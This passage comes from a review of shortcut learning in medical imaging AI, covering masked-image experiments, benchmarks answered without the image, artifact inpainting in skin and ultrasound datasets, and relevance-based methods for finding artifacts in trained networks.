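One way to handle this problem is to measure how well age and similar facts predict the diagnosis without any image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did so for chest radiographs. They used 93,203 images from the public PadChest collection and five findings, including pleural effusion, pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They trained separate networks on full images, images with the lungs removed and images of the lungs alone. For the masked versions, they cut along either the outline of the lungs or a box around them. The box hides the shape of the lungs and most of what lies between them.

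When a box covered the lungs in both the training and test images, the networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for every finding and at least 0.85 for effusion. A simple statistical model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. Those three variables therefore explain at most part of the result, and the networks must have used other information from the uncovered part of the image.

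Sourget and colleagues also took the networks trained on full radiographs and tested them on the masked images, which the skin studies had not done. For every finding, these networks did better on images with the lungs hidden than on images showing only the lungs. When the images showed only the lungs, cropped along their outline, the networks were near or below chance for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue).

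The networks may have scored poorly on lungs alone partly because they had never been trained on images of lungs against a black background. Cropping to the lung outline also removes relevant anatomy, because an effusion collects around the lung. Scores rose considerably when a box left the area next to the lungs visible. The good scores without lungs are better evidence that ordinary networks can use the surroundings, because unfamiliar images would normally lower a score. However, some of those surroundings, such as the heart, are medically relevant.

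For comparison, a radiology resident with five years' experience read 75 images across the five versions. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the findings, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible. The networks evidently used information that was not obvious to a trained reader. But the resident was the only reader and had practised on only ten images, and people can overlook legitimate information as well as artifacts.

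On 22,004 radiographs from another public collection, ChestX-ray14, networks trained on PadChest images with the lungs boxed out scored between 0.52 and 0.58, those trained on lungs alone between 0.53 and 0.60, and those trained on full images between 0.56 and 0.72. Scores would fall like this if the networks had learned quirks of PadChest, but the fall can't be attributed to shortcuts, because the networks trained on lungs alone did about as badly as those trained with the lungs hidden. All the test images were full radiographs, so the networks trained on masked images faced a new type of picture as well as a new source.

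Sourget and colleagues ran the same tests on networks trained to detect glaucoma in Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors look for glaucoma at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained without the disc had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, compared with 0.68 for full images and 0.78 for the disc alone. This is the pattern one would hope for, but when the researchers enlarged the masks for only one of the two classes, even the smallest enlargement tested raised the AUC of the disc-only networks to 1.0. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, so the networks may have been using a shortcut inside the region that doctors examine. Hiding that region can't reveal such a shortcut, because it removes the shortcut along with the signs of disease.

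### Questions answered without the image

Many newer models answer written questions about medical images, and researchers can withhold the whole image and still get an answer. A correct answer then has to come from the question's wording, general medical knowledge or a question the model memorised in training. None of these is a shortcut artifact, but they affect a benchmark similarly, by raising the score without the model having read the image.

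In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on picture quizzes from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. Many of these questions describe the patient, so a doctor would also get some right without the picture. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right without it, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

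Much of this advantage seems to have come from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%. Its score with images rose to 90.9%, presumably because the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest radiographs. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier model in their comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The experiment is analogous to training a network on skin images with the lesion covered. The result shows that the benchmark's text contains patterns that predict the answers, but it does not show that models trained in the usual way depend on them.

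Asadi and colleagues also tested four frontier models of the time without such training, and reported that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. That percentage includes questions the models could have answered correctly by guessing. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 61.5% on MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, and 43.8% without the images. It kept 71% of its original score but only 57% of its margin above the 20% expected from guessing. Counts from a later experiment by Asadi and colleagues also imply much lower retention for Gemini-3-Pro, which answered 335 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) correctly without images, compared with 69% with them.

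Two other papers show how much the result depends on the model. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two models for pathology images, one three times the size of the other, and *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) tests several small general models on four-option medical questions.

| Questions | Model | With image | Without image | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | Gu and colleagues |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | Gu and colleagues |
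| NEJM, image required | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | Gu and colleagues |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | Asadi and colleagues |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | Asadi and colleagues |
| PathVQA | PathoJev-27B | 95.1% | 86.2% | *PathoJev* |
| PathVQA | PathoJev-9B | 94.6% | 62.1% | *PathoJev* |
| Four-option medical questions | Qwen3-VL-4B | 53.9% | 36.5% | *LiteMedCoT-VL* |

The two PathoJev models are almost equally accurate with the image, but the larger one loses far less accuracy when the image is hidden. A high score without images therefore shows that a model could have answered from the text, but the model may still use the image when it has one.

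A low score without images can also be misleading. GPT-4o got only 3.4% of the 175 NEJM questions right, mostly because it refused to answer. Two of the small models in *LiteMedCoT-VL* fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, apparently because they defaulted to one answer position. The instructions also affect the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment.

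A small average gain from including the image could mean that the image rarely affects whether the model answers correctly, or that it helps on many questions and misleads on almost as many. To distinguish these cases, *JMed48k* (2026) sorts 2,579 Japanese licensing-exam questions into four groups for each model: right with and without the image, right only with it, right only without it, and wrong both times.

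### Visual cues in MedQA-MM

Most of these tests concern text. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked for cues inside the images, screening 13,940 images from six sets of multiple-choice questions, including the NEJM and JAMA quizzes.

| Visual cue | Number flagged | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Text left in the image | 5,645 | 65 high-risk cases in which the text could reveal or strongly narrow down the answer |
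| Arrows, circles and other overlays | 4,970 | 200 image pairs, with and without the mark |
| Visible demographic or contextual features | 2,642 | No comparison of edited images |
| Devices and traces of treatment | 955 | 9 confirmed shortcuts and 48 borderline cases |

The screening also covered traces of the scanner or source. A flag means only that a cue is present, and a device can be what the question is about. The small number of confirmed device shortcuts suggests that drains and implants are not a major problem in these quizzes. It is weak evidence about radiograph collections such as CheXpert, whose images come from routine care and were not chosen to illustrate a question.

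Wang and colleagues tested the effect of arrows and similar marks by removing them. GPT-5.4 picked out marks that seemed relevant to the answer. The researchers then located each mark, edited a small crop around it and put the crop back into the original image. The model checked that the mark was gone and the medical content intact. Human reviewers accepted 45 of 46 sampled edits.

Each model answered the 200 questions ten times with marks such as arrows and ten times with the marks removed. Some models lost almost no accuracy without the marks. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.75 percentage points and GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55. An arrow shows a model where to look, so removing it makes the question harder even for a model that reads the finding properly once it locates it. The loss measures how much the marks helped. Whether that help counts as a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is meant to test.

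Cues in the answer options mattered at least as much. In 306 questions, the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Rewriting the options to remove that difference lowered accuracy by 6.58 points on average. Thirteen configurations of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options.

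### Benchmarks filtered for image-dependent questions

Wang and colleagues used their results to build MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions that are harder to answer without the image. Accuracy from text alone fell to 5.2%, far below the roughly 20% expected from guessing, since most of the source questions have about five options. This suggests that the filtering kept questions whose text points towards a wrong answer. Models did slightly better with only the image and the options (28.5%) than with the full question (26.6%), which fits this explanation. In a sample of 300 errors, a model used as a judge marked 32 as partly caused by the question text.

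A filter that Asadi and colleagues call B-Clean has a similar effect. It discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. If three models guessed independently on five-option questions, at least one would be right on 49% of them, so the filter removes many questions because of lucky guesses. It left 240 of the 1,042 MicroVQA questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, again below chance. Asadi and colleagues caution against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures. In particular, the drop in GPT-5.1's accuracy does not measure how much text cues had raised its original score.

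### Changing the image instead of removing it

Showing the model a different image avoids some of these problems. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs and swapped in another patient's radiograph. The other patient had either the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. A model that reads the finding should change its answer only when the label is opposite.

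Four of the eight systems broadly used the image. They changed 48–60% of their correct answers when the label changed and 18–26% when it stayed the same. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes every time. Gemma-4-26B, one of the four that used the image, declined to answer every question about a finding when it received no image. Removing the image would have shown a total collapse in its performance without revealing anything about how it normally answers.

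But two patients' radiographs differ in more than the finding. A patient with a collapsed lung may also have a drain, so a system whose answers match the label could be responding to the drain. The direction of the X-ray beam may differ too. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only radiographs with the same view, the margin between the two kinds of change shrank from 23–42 points to 16–34 points. The four systems still used the image, but the swap can't show which part of it they used.

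Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, erased only the lesions from endoscopy images, radiographs and other scans by inpainting, which fills the area with plausible tissue. To control for models reacting to signs of editing, he also inpainted a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the same image and left the lesion intact. Nine frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, still reported 41–62% of the erased lesions.

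A small model that Gurram trained on such edited images had a false-report rate of only 9.6%, but it missed all 48 cases of collapsed lung in a new group of patients. He traced this to a shortage of positive examples in training, made worse by a later training stage that pushed the model towards answering "absent". A low rate of false reports can therefore come from a bias towards that answer as well as from better reading of the image.

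The figure of 41–62% may also overstate how often the frontier models answered without visual evidence. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images Gurram had edited, reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so the inpainting may have left parts of the lesion or secondary signs of disease. The physicians' readings gave the strongest evidence of successful erasure in colonoscopy, where the frontier models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

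## Adding and removing artifacts in test images

Covering the lesion shows what a network could learn from the rest of the picture, while adding or removing one artifact in a test image shows whether a trained network uses that artifact. Everything else stays the same, including the patient, the mole, the camera and the network, so any change in the predicted probability of cancer must come from the edit. Comparing unedited photographs with and without a ruler gives much weaker evidence, because the two groups also differ in whom doctors photographed and why.

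The test doesn't require access to the network's internals, so researchers could also use it on a commercial system, with ink and scale bars as the artifacts. Removing an artifact from images that naturally contain it shows how much the model's existing results depend on it, while adding it to other images shows what would happen if it appeared in new places. Only removal is directly relevant to a benchmark score, because a benchmark contains the artifact only where it occurred naturally.

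### What an edit can get wrong

In practice, every software edit changes more than the artifact. Painting out a coloured patch replaces it with generated skin, and a network may react to the odd texture or to a leftover rim of colour. A pasted patch can cover part of the lesion. *Echo-DM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems with software that removes measurement marks from ultrasound scans. Methods that need an outline of each mark carry any errors in the outline into the edited image, while methods that work without one can smooth the tissue texture and alter parts of the background that had no marks.

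Generative models that redraw the whole picture can change even more. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained one to add or remove signs that dermatologists look for in moles, such as irregular pigmentation. At first, about 80% of its test images had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. Correcting the random noise from which the model starts each picture reduced this to between 7% and 13%. Edits meant to increase pigmentation still raised a different sign, a blue-whitish veil, more than pigmentation itself, according to a separate network that scored the images. A melanoma classifier's response to such an edit therefore can't be attributed to pigmentation alone.

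Rahman and colleagues tested their edits on classifiers whose behaviour they knew in advance. They trained 16 to recognise a single sign, using pairs of images that were similar in the other signs, and the edits correctly identified the sign in all 16. They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, from which a network can't learn anything about melanoma. Some of these also showed statistically significant responses to the edits. The edits concerned signs of disease, but the same control is useful for artifacts. A change in output after an artifact is edited is stronger evidence that a classifier has linked the artifact to a diagnosis if a network trained on shuffled labels does not change in the same way.

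### Patches painted out and pasted in

Nauta and colleagues tested a classifier trained on their ISIC Archive download, in which patches lie beside 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They started from VGG16, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs. They left the layers that extract visual features unchanged and trained only the final layers, using 80% of the ISIC images. They flagged every image with a predicted probability of malignancy above 0.4, a fairly low threshold that they chose to catch more cancers.

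To remove the patches, they used an inpainting network trained to fill holes in celebrity portraits. They trained it further to fill random ellipses cut near the edges of skin photographs. These photographs contained no patches, so the network could learn to produce only skin. They then used it to paint out the patches in the benign test images.

For the opposite test, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones. Some of the pasted patches overlapped the lesion, so they checked the 492 malignant test images by hand and kept 361. Using all 492 made no significant difference to the results.

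| Test images | Edit | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | Patch painted out | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.788 |
| Malignant (361) | Patch pasted in | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.191 |
| Benign, no patch | Random ellipse painted over | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| Malignant, no patch | Random ellipse painted over | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.870 |

Painting out the patch raised the predicted probability of cancer in 99.7% of the benign images, by 0.27 on average, and pushed 21% of them over the threshold. The classifier clearly used the patch, but it still classified almost four in five of these images as benign without it, so it must have used other information too.

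Pasting artifacts into the images had a much larger effect. The classifier flagged about 320 of the 361 cancers before the edit and 69 after it. Nauta and colleagues report that the prediction changed from malignant to benign for 69.5% of all 361 images. That is 78% of the cancers the classifier had originally flagged.

The last two rows of the table show the results when a random ellipse was painted over in images without a patch, to check whether painted skin by itself disturbs the classifier. The effect was small, with a slight shift towards "benign". Nauta and colleagues looked at the images with the largest drops in predicted probability and found that in many of them the ellipse had covered part of the lesion. In a few, it had covered ruler marks, which suggests that the classifier may also have been using rulers. Some drops had no obvious cause.

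A pasted patch might also lower the predicted probability by hiding something useful at the edge of the image. To test this, the researchers painted skin over the exact area each patch had covered. This did not produce the large drops, so the patch itself had caused them, not its position.

Neither check shows that the classifier reacted to the disc because it had learned to associate discs with benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues also retrained a second network on images with the patches painted out, and its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches in. Subtracting this loss of 33 points from the original classifier's 70 leaves about 37 points that could be due to training on images with patches. This estimate is rough, because the two networks may differ in other ways, but it suggests that the original classifier's fall from 0.886 to 0.191 considerably overstates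 the effect of the learned shortcut. It also fits the earlier finding by Rieger and colleagues that a network trained without patched images did better on the test set that included them.

### How much of the specificity came from the patch

The original classifier had a specificity of 0.750 on the full test set and 0.537 without the patched images. Tests on images with the patches painted out show that less than half of this 21-point gap comes from the patches themselves.

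The table below works this out for 1,000 benign test images, of which 460 have a patch.

| Version of the patched images | Cleared, of 460 with patches | Cleared, of 540 without | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As photographed | 460 | 290 | 0.750 |
| Patches painted out | 362 | 290 | 0.652 |
| If these moles were as hard as the others | 247 | 290 | 0.537 |

Painting out the patches costs 98 correct answers, or about 10 percentage points of specificity:

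0.46 × (0.999 − 0.788) ≈ 0.10.

The rest of the gap arises because the patched images remain easier for the classifier even without their patches:

0.46 × (0.788 − 0.537) ≈ 0.12.

Apart from rounding, the two parts add up to the 21-point gap.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that patches are as common in the test set as in the whole download. This assumption is safe because the specificities of 0.750, 0.537 and 0.999 are consistent with each other only if about 46% of the benign test images have a patch.

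A shakier assumption is that the classifier gives the same answer for a painted-out image as for a photograph of the same mole taken without a patch. Painting over a random ellipse raised specificity by 2 points. If painting out a patch has the same effect, the true specificity without patches is nearer 0.766 than 0.788, and the gap divides almost evenly, at a little under 11 points each. Leftover colour from a patch would also make the patch's contribution look too small, but badly painted skin would make it look too large if it made the classifier more likely to label a mole malignant.

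The 10 points also depend on the threshold of 0.4. Most patched images started with a predicted probability close to zero, so fewer of them would have crossed a higher threshold after the edit. The calculation does not measure the change in AUC, which could have been larger or smaller.

"Easier" is a loose term here, because the remaining 12 points cover everything else that sets the patched images apart, possibly including other shortcuts such as traces of the camera. The 10 points are therefore an estimate for the patch alone, not for every shortcut in these images. Training without patches would not lower accuracy by that much, since the retrained network did about as well overall.

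The large fall in sensitivity does not count toward this sum. It came from pasting patches into malignant images, and no malignant image in the download has a patch, so this combination did not affect the reported score. Sensitivity could, however, fall in a clinic that places such patches beside suspicious moles.

Researchers could do a similar calculation for ink and vignetting in ISIC 2019, because Wegley and colleagues made masks that match each image's resolution, which an inpainting program requires. Their masks for rulers and hair are combined, so an edit based on them would remove both.

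### A microscope frame added to melanoma images

With natural artifacts, it's hard to know how strongly the artifact was linked to a diagnosis in the training data. Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting a black circular frame, like the view through a microscope, into 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and into no other class. They trained three types of network to classify the images into the eight diagnoses, then compared the results on clean test images with those on the same images with the frame added to every one.

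| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, all framed | Other lesions called melanoma, clean | Other lesions called melanoma, all framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 2% | 85% |
| VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 4% | 88% |
| Vision transformer | 0.81 | 0.27 | 4% | 85% |

All three networks classified most framed lesions as melanoma, although fewer than 4% of the training images had the inserted frame. Scores on clean images did not reveal this problem. ResNet50 scored 0.87 on clean images after training with the frames, and 0.88 when Pahde and colleagues trained it on the unaltered dataset.

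The accuracy of 0.28 depends mostly on the mix of diagnoses, so the fall from 0.87 does not measure how much such a frame inflates a benchmark score. If ResNet50 labels 85% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, it can classify at most 15% of them correctly. These lesions make up 82% of the dataset, so they contribute at most 12 points of accuracy. The melanomas contribute at most another 18, for a maximum of 30. If the network labeled lesions the same way in a dataset consisting mostly of melanomas, it would still score well.

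Pahde and colleagues also ran the experiment on heart recordings, adding static noise to half of those from patients with a thickened left ventricle. When every test recording had the noise, false positives for that condition rose from 0% to 43% because the network relied heavily on the noise, but accuracy fell only from 0.96 to 0.94.

The fully framed test set also differs greatly from a benchmark that would inflate the score. Such a benchmark would have the same pattern as the training data, with the frame on a fifth of the melanomas, or 3.6% of all images. The frame could therefore raise accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, if the network would misclassify all of these melanomas without it. The real gain would be smaller, because the network would recognise many of them anyway.

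Rane and colleagues measured the gain directly with a similar frame. They trained nine VGG16 networks, with the frame in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 points. They tested each network on images with the same share of frames and again on clean images. Balanced accuracy was higher on the framed test set than on the clean one, by only 0.2 points at the lowest share and by 7.0 points at the highest.

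The gain of 7.0 points in balanced accuracy means that the share of melanomas the network recognised rose by about 56 points, because balanced accuracy averages over eight classes and only the melanoma images differed between the two test sets. Part of that 56-point gap may reflect poor performance on clean melanomas, since a network trained with frames on nine in ten melanomas can recognise most of them without learning much about how the lesions look. The gap therefore doesn't measure the advantage over a network trained without frames.

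The result at the lowest share is probably more relevant to natural artifacts. A frame that appears on 10% of melanomas and on no other images gives an AUC of 0.55 by itself, similar to the 0.54 to 0.57 calculated earlier for rulers. If rulers behave like the frame, they may add only a fraction of a point to the score, even though a network that has learned to use them could fail badly on a test set with a ruler in every image. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single network and a different artifact.

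### Dark corners that a network had never seen

A network can react strongly to an artifact that it never learned to associate with the diagnosis. In *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal*, Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,250 skin images, half of them melanomas, according to whether they had dark corners. They used the 6,126 images without dark corners for training and validation and the 4,124 with dark corners for testing.

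Pewton and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.88 on validation images without dark corners. On the test images, the AUC fell to 0.61 and specificity was only 0.23. They then filled in the dark corners using two standard inpainting methods. The table gives the results for Telea, the method that had the larger effect on specificity.

| Dark corners | Sensitivity, original | Specificity, original | AUC, original | Sensitivity, filled in | Specificity, filled in | AUC, filled in |
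|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The network classified 99% of the non-melanomas with large dark corners as melanoma. Its training data contained no dark corners, so it can't have learned this from a correlation between dark corners and melanoma. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so a network that uses dark areas to detect melanoma might respond to dark corners as well.

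This makes the microscope frame result harder to interpret. A network trained on the unaltered ISIC 2019 images might also call some framed lesions melanoma, and Pahde and colleagues report only the clean accuracy of their unaltered networks. Dark corners are also somewhat more common with melanoma in ISIC 2019, so a network that is more likely to predict melanoma when it detects any dark border would score slightly higher on the benchmark, even if it had not learned the link in training.

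Filling in large dark corners raised specificity from 0.01 to 0.50 but lowered sensitivity from 0.99 to 0.72, so much of the change was a general shift towards predicting "not melanoma". The AUC, which these shifts don't affect, rose by 10 points but remained 20 points below the validation result. Filling in small dark corners made no real difference, and the AUC stayed about 25 points below the validation result. Because the gap remained after the corners were filled in, something else must have made those images difficult. The test set may contain harder lesions or images from different cameras, and Pewton and colleagues had to add 1,493 non-melanoma images to balance it.

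The researchers also trained a network on images of both classes with realistic artificial dark corners added. On lesions with large dark corners, its specificity was 0.80, but it detected only 39% of the melanomas, and its AUC of 0.63 was lower than the original network's on filled-in images. These results come from one type of network trained from scratch on 5,512 images. A pretrained network might be less affected by an unfamiliar dark border.

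### Measurement marks in fetal ultrasound

Artifacts can also influence segmentation programs, which outline organs pixel by pixel, even though a mark in the corner of an image doesn't show where a boundary runs. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) found this effect in ultrasound scans from the third trimester of pregnancy, in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*. During an examination, the operator freezes the picture and adds text and calipers, which are small markers at the two ends of the distance to be measured. These marks depend on which part of the body the scan shows, so a program can use them to identify what it should outline. Calipers also lie close to the edges of the structure.

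Lin and colleagues trained a segmentation network on 80% of 3,775 scans and tested it on another 10%. They describe most of the scans as having such marks. After the first test, they painted out the marks in the test scans and ran the network again. The Dice coefficient measures how well the network's outline matches the doctor's. It is twice the area the outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match.

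| View | Dice, with marks | Dice, marks painted out | Agreement before and after marking, in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal head | 77.0% | 70.9% | 89.1% |
| Fetal abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% | 94.8% |
| Fetal femur | 93.8% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Maternal cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% | 82.4% |

Removing the marks lowered the scores by 2 to 6 points. This drop is a much closer measure of score inflation than the results with a frame on every image, because the marks were already in the test scans from routine clinical work. The lower scores are also the relevant ones for a program that outlines organs during a live scan, before the operator has added any marks.

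The painted areas could have caused part of the drop, but the last column provides a check that involves no software editing. Lin and colleagues used 110 screen recordings in which the operator froze the picture and then marked it. The anatomy is identical before and after marking, so a network that ignored the marks would draw the same outline both times, and the agreement would be 100%. Agreement was between 82% and 95% for the original network, and between 95% and 99% for a network trained on scans with the marks painted out. The recordings confirm that the original network reacted to the marks, but not the size of the 2-to-6-point drop, because they show how far the outline moved and not whether it became less accurate.

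In 2024, Lin and colleagues noted that removing calipers was not yet a standard step in preparing fetal scans for segmentation. Some later projects do remove them. *Self-Supervised Ultrasound Representation Learning for Renal Anomaly Prediction in Prenatal Imaging* (2025) removed coloured calipers, text and other overlays from kidney scans before training a classifier, and checked every image by hand. But a visual check can miss traces that a network could detect. Nauta and colleagues warn that if one class had more marks to remove than another, the repaired areas could themselves become an artifact that predicts the diagnosis. They suggest also painting over random areas of other training images, so that repaired areas are no longer associated with one class.

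## Looking for artifacts inside trained networks

Researchers have to suspect an artifact before they can edit it. Nauta and colleagues, for example, already knew about the coloured patches they painted out. To search for artifacts that nobody has noticed, researchers can start from the trained network. They work out which parts of each image influenced the network's output, group the images or neurons, and check whether any group has something odd in common. Most of the results for skin lesions come from Pahde and colleagues, who applied several such methods to networks trained on ISIC 2019.

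### Relevance heatmaps

A relevance heatmap shows how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. A common way to compute one is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the network's score for a diagnosis and passes it back through the layers. At each neuron, LRP divides the relevance among the neurons in the layer below. In the simplest version,

relevance passed to a lower neuron = relevance of the upper neuron × (contribution of that lower neuron / sum of all contributions),

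where a contribution is the lower neuron's activation times the weight of its connection. Suppose two neurons with activations of 2 and 1 feed a third through weights of 3 and 4. They contribute 6 and 4, so if the third neuron has a relevance of 5, they receive 3 and 2. No relevance disappears on the way down. A contribution can also be negative, in which case that part of the image counted against the diagnosis.

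A heatmap that highlights a ruler is a good reason for suspicion, but it covers only one image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual heatmaps can't establish that a network consistently avoids shortcuts. Examining thousands of them is slow, and Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) warn in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the result depends on the examiner's perception and knowledge of the field. Heatmaps can also differ from what a person would expect. For example, the networks that Pahde and colleagues trained with inserted black frames responded mainly to the border of the circle and hardly at all to the rest of the black area.

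### Clusters of heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), sorts the heatmaps automatically. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class. If the classes are mixed, the clusters may simply reproduce them.
2. Compare every pair of heatmaps and build a graph in which similar heatmaps have strong links.
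3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to give each heatmap a few coordinates, so that strongly linked heatmaps end up close together.
4. Divide the heatmaps into clusters, plot them in two dimensions, and look at the images in any cluster that stands apart.

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets with many classes by giving each class a separability score, which is high when its clusters lie far apart relative to their spread. Researchers can then inspect the highest-scoring classes first. They still have to judge whether a cluster reflects an artifact, because a distinct cluster can also form when a network has a rare but medically sound way of recognising a disease.

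Pahde and colleagues first applied SpRAy to a ResNet50 network, using melanoma images. Images with a black circular microscope frame around the lesion formed their own cluster, but images with rulers were scattered across the plot. SpRAy compares images by where the relevance lies in the picture. The frame is always in about the same place, while a ruler can lie on any side of the lesion and at any angle.

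Pahde and colleagues avoided this problem by clustering the relevance of neurons inside the network, which LRP calculates on its way to the pixels. They took the neurons after the third of the network's four main blocks and kept only each neuron's highest relevance anywhere in the image, discarding its position. The melanoma images with rulers now formed a clear cluster, as did the nevus images with coloured patches. The benign keratosis images formed two such clusters, one with camera reflections and one with marks from a skin marker.

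The skin-marker cluster is surprising because researchers usually suspect that surgical ink leads networks to classify lesions as malignant. The near-zero correlation that Bissoto and colleagues found between ink and melanoma doesn't rule out a link with one benign diagnosis, because they grouped all benign lesions together. The cluster doesn't show how strong such a link is, or how many keratoses the network would diagnose differently without the ink.

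### Clusters of neurons

Researchers can also cluster neurons instead of images. Pahde and colleagues recorded each neuron's relevance for every image of a class and placed neurons that mattered for the same images close together. They then looked at the images for which each unusual neuron was most relevant. For melanoma, one group responded to rulers and another to a bluish tint. The groups for nevi responded to rulers, white hairs or lines, and patches, and those for benign keratosis responded to rulers and reflections.

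Rulers appear in all three lists, and the ruler neurons for melanoma and benign keratosis were the same, so the network does not simply treat a ruler as a sign of melanoma. The ruler may count in favour of one diagnosis and against another, or the network may combine it with other features. The clusters alone can't show which explanation is right, but adding a ruler to images of each class would help to settle this.

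The bluish tint may be clinically meaningful rather than an artifact. Dermatologists look for a blue-whitish veil over a mole as a sign of melanoma, and a neuron that responds to blue could be detecting the veil, a camera's colour balance, or both. A dermatologist would have to look at the images to decide.

Pahde and colleagues also tried DORA, which compares neurons by their activations instead of their relevance. It collects the images that activate each neuron most and measures how strongly the other neurons respond to them. On the melanoma images, it picked out neurons that responded to rulers and white hair. Activations show what a neuron responds to, but not whether the response affected the diagnosis.

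### Prototypes

Clustering usually draws attention to outliers, so a very common artifact may not stand out. In Pahde and colleagues' heart recordings, half of those showing a thickened left ventricle had added noise. Clustering grouped the noisy recordings together, but they looked like part of the network's normal behaviour for that diagnosis.

Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) describe the common ways a network reaches a diagnosis as well as the unusual ones. The method fits a Gaussian mixture (a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds) to the relevance of the inner neurons. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, for which researchers can list the most important neurons and the closest images. For the heart recordings, one prototype clearly depended on the noise and covered 50% of the test data, which matches the share of recordings with added noise.

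PCX produced a less expected prototype for nevi, based on red skin. This fits the correlation between red colour and nevi that Rane and colleagues reported.

The table lists what each method picked out in ISIC 2019, along with some failures, a few of them from other datasets.

| Method | Picked out in ISIC 2019 | Missed or hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters of heatmaps | Black circular frames | Rulers |
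| Clusters of images, by relevance of inner neurons | Rulers and frames (melanoma), patches (nevi), reflections and skin marker (benign keratosis) | Noise in heart recordings, which did not stand out |
| Clusters of neurons, by relevance | Rulers and bluish tint (melanoma), rulers, white hair and patches (nevi), rulers and reflections (benign keratosis) | Skin marker in benign keratosis; artificially brightened chest radiographs |
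| PCX | Inserted frame (melanoma), red skin (nevi) | Pacemakers, which had no clear prototype of their own |

No single method is enough, as the brightened radiographs show. When Pahde and colleagues grouped the images, the brightened ones formed an obvious cluster, but no group of neurons stood out, and the images that activated the relevant neurons did not look unusually bright. PCX spread the images with pacemakers over several prototypes, although one neuron that appeared to respond to such devices was important in nearly all of them. The failures might differ in another network or layer. In the endoscopy images of HyperKvasir, PCX found a prototype for an inserted timestamp in a ResNet50 but not in a vision transformer.

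Pahde and colleagues inserted some of these artifacts themselves and knew about others from earlier work, so their experiments mostly test whether the methods can find known artifacts. We can't tell from these results how many unknown ones the methods miss.

A more recent approach describes suspected artifacts in words. *S²COPE* (2026) used a vision-language model on 29,967 ISIC images to generate visual concepts that help with diagnosis. Without being given artifact names or patch labels, it produced descriptions such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". The researchers then used patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter on. Of the images the filter selected, 95.5% contained an artifact, and it found 83.4% of all images that contained one. A phrase is much easier to check than a cluster of neurons, but it can only describe what the vision-language model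 can recognise.

### Concept activation vectors

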